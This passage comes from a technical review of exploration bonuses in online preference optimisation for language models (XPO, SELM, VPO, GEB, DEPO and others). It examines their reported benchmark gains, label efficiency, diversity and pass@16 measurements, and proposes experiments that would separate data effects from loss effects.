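On AlpacaEval 2, the gains are less even. With Llama 3 and the KL penalty, DPO scored 25.72 and the three versions of GEB scored 28.27, 26.10 and 24.90, in the order of the table. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, DPO solved 67.6 per cent and the GEB models 69.2, 68.4 and 71.0 per cent. The version that did worst on AlpacaEval did best on MATH-500 and had the highest win rate on held-out prompts. If one formula really explored better than the others, one might expect more agreement between the tests. (A separate experiment on harder mathematics problems found larger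 gains.)

### Reports for SE-POPO, COPO and DEPO

Chen and colleagues report that SE-POPO beat both DPO and XPO by a large margin on all their benchmarks. But they trained SE-POPO without its outer loop and with a stronger initial bonus than XPO's, so its gain over XPO could come from the strength of the bonus rather than its design. Plain iterative DPO also already wins 91 per cent of the time against the initial model, which leaves little room for improvement on that measure.

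Bai and colleagues report that COPO outperformed several strong online methods on Zephyr and Llama 3, in following instructions and on academic tests. COPO's experiment uses the same rounds as SELM's, so it has the same design limits. COPO also made Zephyr's responses longer in the last round, so only its length-controlled scores can separate better answers from longer ones.

Some of DEPO's figures are identical to those from the SE-POPO experiments, so it adds less independent evidence than a third set of experiments normally would.

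### A higher score or fewer labels

According to the theorems in this literature, a model can reach a given quality with fewer labeled comparisons. To test this, one would plot score against the number of labels and compare how many labels each method needs to reach the same score. Most of the experiments instead give both methods the same number of labels and compare their final scores.

In the XPO results, DPO gained 3.65 points on AlpacaEval in the last round, from 20,000 comparisons, but trailed XPO by 2.02 points. At that pace, DPO would need about 11,000 more comparisons to match XPO, so XPO would have saved roughly 16 per cent of the labels. But scores often differ by 2 points between seeds, so the true saving could be twice as large or zero.

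On Zephyr, the same conversion gives an absurd answer for SELM. DPO gained only 0.07 points in its last round, so at that pace it would need another 29 rounds to catch up. More likely, DPO had levelled off and SELM reached a higher level. That would be a useful result, but it wouldn't show that SELM learns faster.

The bonus also does not consistently reduce the number of rounds needed to pass a given score. On Zephyr, DPO passed 22 points after two rounds and SELM after three. On Llama 3, both passed 33 after two. In the XPO experiment, DPO passed 23 on AlpacaEval after one round and XPO after two, but on Arena-Hard, XPO passed 23 after two rounds and DPO after three. With only three points on each curve, random variation can easily change which method passes a score first.

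Zhang and colleagues report that on Zephyr, SELM won a head-to-head comparison with a DPO model trained on twice as much data. Of the SELM experiments, this comes closest to measuring label efficiency. But if DPO had already levelled off, doubling its data would have helped little, so SELM could have won without learning any faster.

Xie and colleagues claim that XPO matches existing methods with significantly less data. They compare XPO, which used two responses per prompt, with the model that Dong and colleagues trained with the original pipeline, which used eight. XPO scored lower than the earlier model on AlpacaEval (29.35 against 31.7) and higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1). However, their plain DPO baseline also used only two responses per prompt, and it beat the earlier model on Arena-Hard with a score of 24.9. The bonus therefore explains at most 2.3 points of XPO's 4.1-point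 lead on Arena-Hard, and the reduction in generated responses came from a change that both methods shared.

The PaLM 2 summarisation test is better suited to the question because it measures progress throughout training. VPO is not ahead in the early part of the curves. If its advantage appears only late, VPO needs fewer labels to reach a high win rate but not a moderate one. That would be consistent with the theory, since exploration slows progress at first.

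The simulated bandits of Cen and colleagues give the clearest measurements of learning speed, because averaging over many runs reduces the noise that makes the language-model results hard to interpret. In these simulations, VPO again did worse than online DPO at first and better later, but no response was extremely rare.

There is also evidence that choosing responses by their uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed when no language model is being trained. Xie and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only a reward model and used it to choose among responses from a fixed language model. Active exploration helped, but Dwaracherla and colleagues estimated uncertainty explicitly, for example with several reward models. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a bonus that only lowers the probability of familiar responses would help.

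### What a three-round experiment can detect

With three rounds, the bonus has at most two chances to change which responses the labeller sees. The theorems describe hundreds or thousands of rounds, in which one policy can try responses that turn out to be poor and the next can try others. An exploring method might therefore do worse than DPO over three rounds but better over 300, or it might gain early for reasons unrelated to exploration. Longer runs would distinguish these cases, but among the original language-model tests, only the PaLM 2 experiment comes close to being long enough.

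The results also depend on the labeller. PairRM, which labels the training responses, has 0.4 billion parameters, while GPT-4 judges the final responses on AlpacaEval. If the two disagree about a new kind of response, a model can find the responses that PairRM ranks highest and still score worse on the benchmark. Good results therefore require both successful exploration and a labeller that judges the new responses well, so poor results don't prove that exploration failed.

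Saving labels also matters less with AI labellers, because ranking responses with PairRM takes far less compute than generating them and updating a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The economic case for an optimism bonus is stronger when people provide the labels. Xie and colleagues motivate XPO by the amount of human feedback that existing methods need, but the XPO, VPO and SELM experiments with language models all used AI labellers.

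The models were small and date from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model may already produce good responses often enough for ordinary sampling to find them, which would make the bonus less useful. But it may also generalise better from a few surprising successes, which would make each discovery more valuable. Results on Zephyr and Llama 3 8B cannot show which effect is larger.

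## Whether the trained models generate different responses

A small gain on a benchmark could come from better exploration or from some other effect of adding a term to the loss. Exploration explains the gain only if the bonus makes the model sample responses that a plain DPO model would rarely sample, and the labels on those responses then change the reward estimate. In the example with A, B and C, the model has to start producing C, and C's wins over A have to raise C's estimated reward.

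The change in sampling is easy to measure in principle. One can train one model with the bonus, $\pi_b$, and one without it, $\pi_d$, for the same number of rounds, and then average $\log(\pi_b/\pi_d)$ over responses drawn from $\pi_b$. A response with a log-ratio of 7 is about 1,100 times rarer under plain DPO. The average will be above zero even for two DPO runs with different random seeds, so to show an effect, the bonus has to produce a clearly larger value than a new seed does. Nobody seems to have published this average for any of the bonuses. The published measurements are less direct, and some are too indirect to help.

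### Reward scores and training curves

Zhang and colleagues had SELM models answer about 2,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts and scored the answers with PairRM. In round two, scores for models trained with a larger $\alpha$ were concentrated at higher rewards. Scores also rose from round to round, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as exploration followed by exploitation.

The models produced these answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. The spread of scores therefore reflects differences between prompts, not variety in the answers to any one of them. Exploration depends on what a model samples, and a model that produces A 51 per cent of the time and C 49 per cent of the time has the same greedy answer as one that always produces A. PairRM also labelled the training data, so its scores should rise during any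 successful preference training, with or without a bonus. A model that explores should at first produce some answers that PairRM scores badly.

The implicit rewards are no more informative about what the trained models generate. SELM and DPO share a reference policy in round one, so SELM's higher implicit rewards for held-out responses, which other language models wrote, mean only that SELM gives those responses a higher probability than DPO does.

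The ablation shows that the size of $\alpha$ matters. At $\alpha=0.0001$, SELM behaved much like iterative DPO on AlpacaEval, while a large $\alpha$ made it less effective. If $\beta$ was 0.1, the DPO loss's initial gradient with respect to each compared response's log-probability was 500 times as large as the bonus's at $\alpha=0.0001$, and 50 times as large at $\alpha=0.001$, the value chosen for Zephyr.

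For VPO, the evidence is that the win rate swings more during training. Cen and colleagues attribute this to more varied data, but they did not measure how varied the data was. The bonus also acts directly on the model's weights by making rejected responses less likely, and larger or less consistent updates can also make the win rate swing. Running online DPO at a higher learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

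Exploration can't explain COPO's early lead over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, Bai and colleagues found COPO ahead by 5.9 points with Zephyr and 2.8 points with Llama 3 after round one, before the bonus could have affected the data. They attribute the improvement to better coverage of possible responses, but then the leads should have grown once the bonus began to influence the data. Instead, they were down to 4.7 and 2.4 points after round three. The DPO scores are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so part of the lead may come from differences between the two groups' set-ups.

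### What GEB's samples look like

GEB is a good test case because Li and colleagues examined the sampled responses and because its gains persisted when they repeated each experiment five times. With the KL penalty, its three versions had average win rates 1.0 to 3.1 points above plain DPO's, and five of the six differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

In the last round, GEB's models sampled more responses with a low probability under $\pi_{\rm ref}$ than the DPO model did. This is what the bonus is supposed to achieve, but other changes would have the same effect. For any policy,

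$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\big]=-H(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The average therefore falls if the policy becomes more random or moves further from the reference. Plain DPO with a higher sampling temperature would do the first, and a smaller $\beta$ would usually do the second. Length matters as well, since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Thirty extra tokens with a typical probability of 0.7 lower it by 11, even if they add nothing new.

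A response can also be rare under $\pi_{\rm ref}$ but common under the plain DPO model, which has also had three rounds to move away from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The comparison has to use the DPO model's probabilities to show that the bonus led to responses that plain DPO would not have produced.

Li and colleagues also counted distinct word sequences. The distinct-$n$ score is the number of different $n$-word sequences in a body of text divided by the total number of such sequences, so repetition lowers it.

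| Sequence length | DPO | GEB, $2-\pi$ | GEB, $1/\pi$ | GEB, $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.0189 | 0.0192 | 0.0191 | 0.0192 |
| 2 words | 0.2700 | 0.2694 | 0.2738 | 0.2730 |
| 3 words | 0.6349 | 0.6323 | 0.6401 | 0.6391 |
| 4 words | 0.8418 | 0.8420 | 0.8448 | 0.8447 |

They conclude that GEB's samples are generally more diverse, but the differences are tiny, and the version with $2-\pi$ scores below DPO on two- and three-word sequences. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) replaced the DPO loss with a different preference loss and measured diversity over 25 responses to each prompt. The two-word score rose from 0.29 to between 0.33 and 0.35, an increase at least ten times the largest two-word change in the table. The data and sampling differed, but the score can clearly change much more than it did with GEB.

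This near-zero result is weak evidence against exploration. Distinct-$n$ counts a rewording as new and can miss a new idea expressed in common phrases. If the samples cover many prompts, most of the variety comes from the prompts. Exploration also doesn't require diversity. In the example with A, B and C, the hopeful policy is less diverse than the reference policy because it produces C 98 per cent of the time, but C is the response that needed testing.

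Li and colleagues also checked that the less probable responses were not nonsense. GPT-4 rated coherence from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (no coherent meaning), and with the KL penalty the averages were 1.24 for DPO and 1.08 to 1.32 for GEB. The bonus apparently did not harm coherence, but 1.24 is oddly poor for an ordinary chat model, so the ratings may not be very reliable.

### A very small bonus

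According to Li and colleagues, GEB performs stably when the bonus is between a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss. A larger bonus interferes with learning from the comparisons, and a smaller one brings the results back to those of plain DPO.

That range determines the size of the bonus's gradient, because for the bonuses $-\pi$ and $1/\pi$ the derivative with respect to $\log\pi$ is as large as the bonus itself. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 per comparison, so the bonus has a gradient between about 0.007 and 0.0000007. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss has a gradient of 0.05 on each compared response, which is 7 times larger than the bonus's gradient at the top of the range and about 70,000 times larger at the bottom. The bonus's gradient is smaller still if the code uses average token probabilities instead of the probability of the whole response.

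A bonus that weak could hardly change which responses a model samples in three rounds. If the gains are similar across the whole range, they probably don't depend on the strength of the bonus. Gains from exploration should depend on it more clearly.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested DEPO with four bonus weights and got the best results at $\alpha=\sqrt T$, with an average reward of −1.94 on held-out prompts from the training distribution. At a tenth of that weight, the average was −3.89, well below plain DPO's −2.36. A weaker bonus should bring the results closer to plain DPO's, so either the weight has an irregular effect or these averages vary a lot between runs.

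In an ablation of GEB on Mistral, Li and colleagues compared a bonus on rejected responses alone with a bonus on all responses, using three versions of GEB and three divergences. The bonus on rejected responses alone had the higher win rate in all nine cases. On average, it beat the matching run without a bonus by 1.8 points, while the bonus on all responses beat it by 0.6.

About two thirds of the gain therefore depends on not applying the bonus to preferred responses. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of good responses does direct harm, which hides part of the benefit of exploring. But a bonus on rejected responses is also an extra penalty for losing a comparison, and that penalty could help even if the model doesn't find any new responses. A DPO loss that only weights rejected responses more heavily would be a useful control.

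### New answers or more variety in mathematics

The mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to the situation a bonus is meant for. They started with about 17,000 problems and removed about 5,000 that the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts. They trained on the other 12,000, using pairs of responses in which an automatic verifier had marked one correct and the other wrong. The table gives pass@16, the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

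| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 |
| GEB, $2-\pi$ | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 |
| GEB, $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)+1$ | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain there is fewer than two problems. The OlympiadBench result is stronger. Its percentages are consistent with a set of 675 problems, of which the GEB models solved 46 to 54 more than DPO did. Random variation in the sampled answers is unlikely to explain that gain, although a different training run might give a smaller one.

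Li and colleagues see these gains as evidence of better exploration where correct answers are rare. But pass@16 can also rise because a model keeps using several approaches. For example, one model might solve problem 1 in 20 per cent of attempts and never solve problem 2, while another solves each in 10 per cent of attempts. Both average 10 per cent, but their pass@16 scores are 49 and 81 per cent respectively. If the base model could already solve both problems, the second model scores higher because it kept an ability that the first lost, not because it discovered a new one.

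The base model's pass@16 would help to separate the two explanations, but the published comparison includes only DPO and GEB. If Qwen2.5-7B solves 29 per cent of the AIME problems in 16 attempts before training, GEB has preserved variety that DPO destroyed. If it solves only 20 per cent, GEB has improved the model, though perhaps only by making it succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. Single-attempt success rates would help to check this.

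The filter also keeps many problems that are not very hard for the model. If the model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, it will fail both of the filter's tries 81 per cent of the time, and the problem will be kept. Ordinary sampling would solve such a problem within 16 attempts about as often.

The training data could provide a more direct measure of discovery. Each pair needs a correct response, so a problem contributes no pairs until the model first solves it. One could therefore count the problems each method had solved by the end of each round, but Li and colleagues don't report this count.

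Retained variety seems the more likely explanation and the one to measure first, because the three versions of GEB have such similar results. At the reference policy, the $1/\pi$ bonus averaged over $\pi_{\rm ref}$ lowers the probability of rare responses, while the $-\pi$ bonus raises it slightly. But in practice all three versions penalize rejected responses, which here are wrong answers. Lowering the probability of the model's usual wrong answers leaves more probability for its other attempts, which raises pass@16 if some of them are right. Over many rounds the same mechanism could lead to real discoveries, so both explanations could hold.

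DEPO's test on programming problems is equally hard to interpret. Zhang, Tang and colleagues labelled programs by running them on test cases. DEPO solved more problems at the first attempt than DPO did, by 4.9 percentage points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones. The smaller gain on hard problems is weak evidence against the bonus mainly uncovering rare solutions, because the difficulty labels are a poor guide to which solutions were rare for the starting model. That model did better on hard problems than on medium ones, 6.9 against 3.8 per cent.

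### Measuring novelty of meaning

The closest thing to a semantic measurement under these bonuses is also from Zhang, Tang and colleagues. They calculated an effective dimension, which measures how evenly the hidden-state differences between paired responses, the same ones that DEPO's bonus uses, spread over the 512 available directions:

$$\frac{d_{\rm eff}}{d}=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{d\;\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2},$$

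where $\Sigma$ sums the outer products of the differences and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The reported values are 0.73 for DPO, 0.75 for XPO, 0.77 for SE-POPO's bonus and 0.81 for DEPO. The share of the total variation in the ten strongest directions falls from 0.69 for DPO to 0.59 for DEPO. On both measures, the comparisons collected with a bonus cover more kinds of difference.

These two sets of numbers cannot both be right. If 10 of 512 directions hold 69 per cent of the variation, the formula gives an effective dimension of at most 4 per cent, not the reported 73. At least one measure must differ from its stated definition. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but there are no error bars, and a different seed might change the effective dimension by as much as XPO's bonus did.

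Recent work on reasoning models has better ways to measure diversity, although it tests other methods. *DSDR* (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate the diversity of 32 solutions to a problem from 1 to 10, based on differences in meaning, logic and formulas, and reported the ratings alongside pass@32. This approach can count two wordings of the same proof as one idea. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses hidden states to choose a small, varied subset from a large batch of responses, then checks whether the subset contains a correct one. Its measure of novelty therefore has to pick out useful responses, since verifying merely odd ones is wasted effort.

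A bonus may also add little. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents an extra reward for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. Training on task success alone expanded the range of problems the agents could solve more than training with the bonus did. The base model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of search queries per problem, which left little room for more variety. However, a memory conflict stopped the run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000, so the comparison is not quite fair.

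### An experiment that would settle it

The most useful experiment would separate the bonus's effect on the data collected from its direct effect on the weights. Researchers would train one model with the bonus and one with plain DPO, saving the comparisons collected in each run. They would then use plain DPO to train fresh copies of the starting model on each dataset. If the copies trained on the bonus run's data do better, the bonus has improved the data. If they do no better but the bonus model scores higher than the DPO model, its advantage comes from the extra term in the loss.

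In related work on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) compares alternating between separate rounds of exploration and optimisation with adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward. With the same training compute, the alternating method did better. This suggests that rewarding novelty inside the training objective may be a poor way to use novel data, even when the data are valuable.

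The tasks should have checkable answers of known rarity. Suppose 1,000 problems each have a correct answer that the starting model gives once in 1,000 attempts. Estimating that rate even roughly takes about 10,000 samples per problem. With two samples per problem in each of 30 rounds, sampling at the original rate would solve about 58 problems at least once. A method that doubled this to 116 would be clearly distinguishable from chance, although several training seeds would still be necessary. Thirty rounds is modest compared with GEB's simulated bandit experiment, which found the rare best arm over 5,000 rounds of 64 samples each.

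For every first success, the experiment should record the response's probability under the plain DPO model, the bonus model's pre-label estimate of its chance of winning, and how often similar responses appeared in the next round. These records would show whether the label changed the estimate or the model produced a good response by chance and continued as before. Two further controls, plain DPO at a higher sampling temperature and DPO with an extra penalty on rejected responses, would test whether more random sampling or the penalty could explain the successes.

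Finally, the experiment should plot performance against the number of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) does this for a method that models reward uncertainty explicitly and chooses informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Because the baseline was offline, this tenfold reduction combines the benefit of collecting data during training with the benefit of exploring well. An optimism bonus has to be compared with online DPO that uses the same number of labels in every round.
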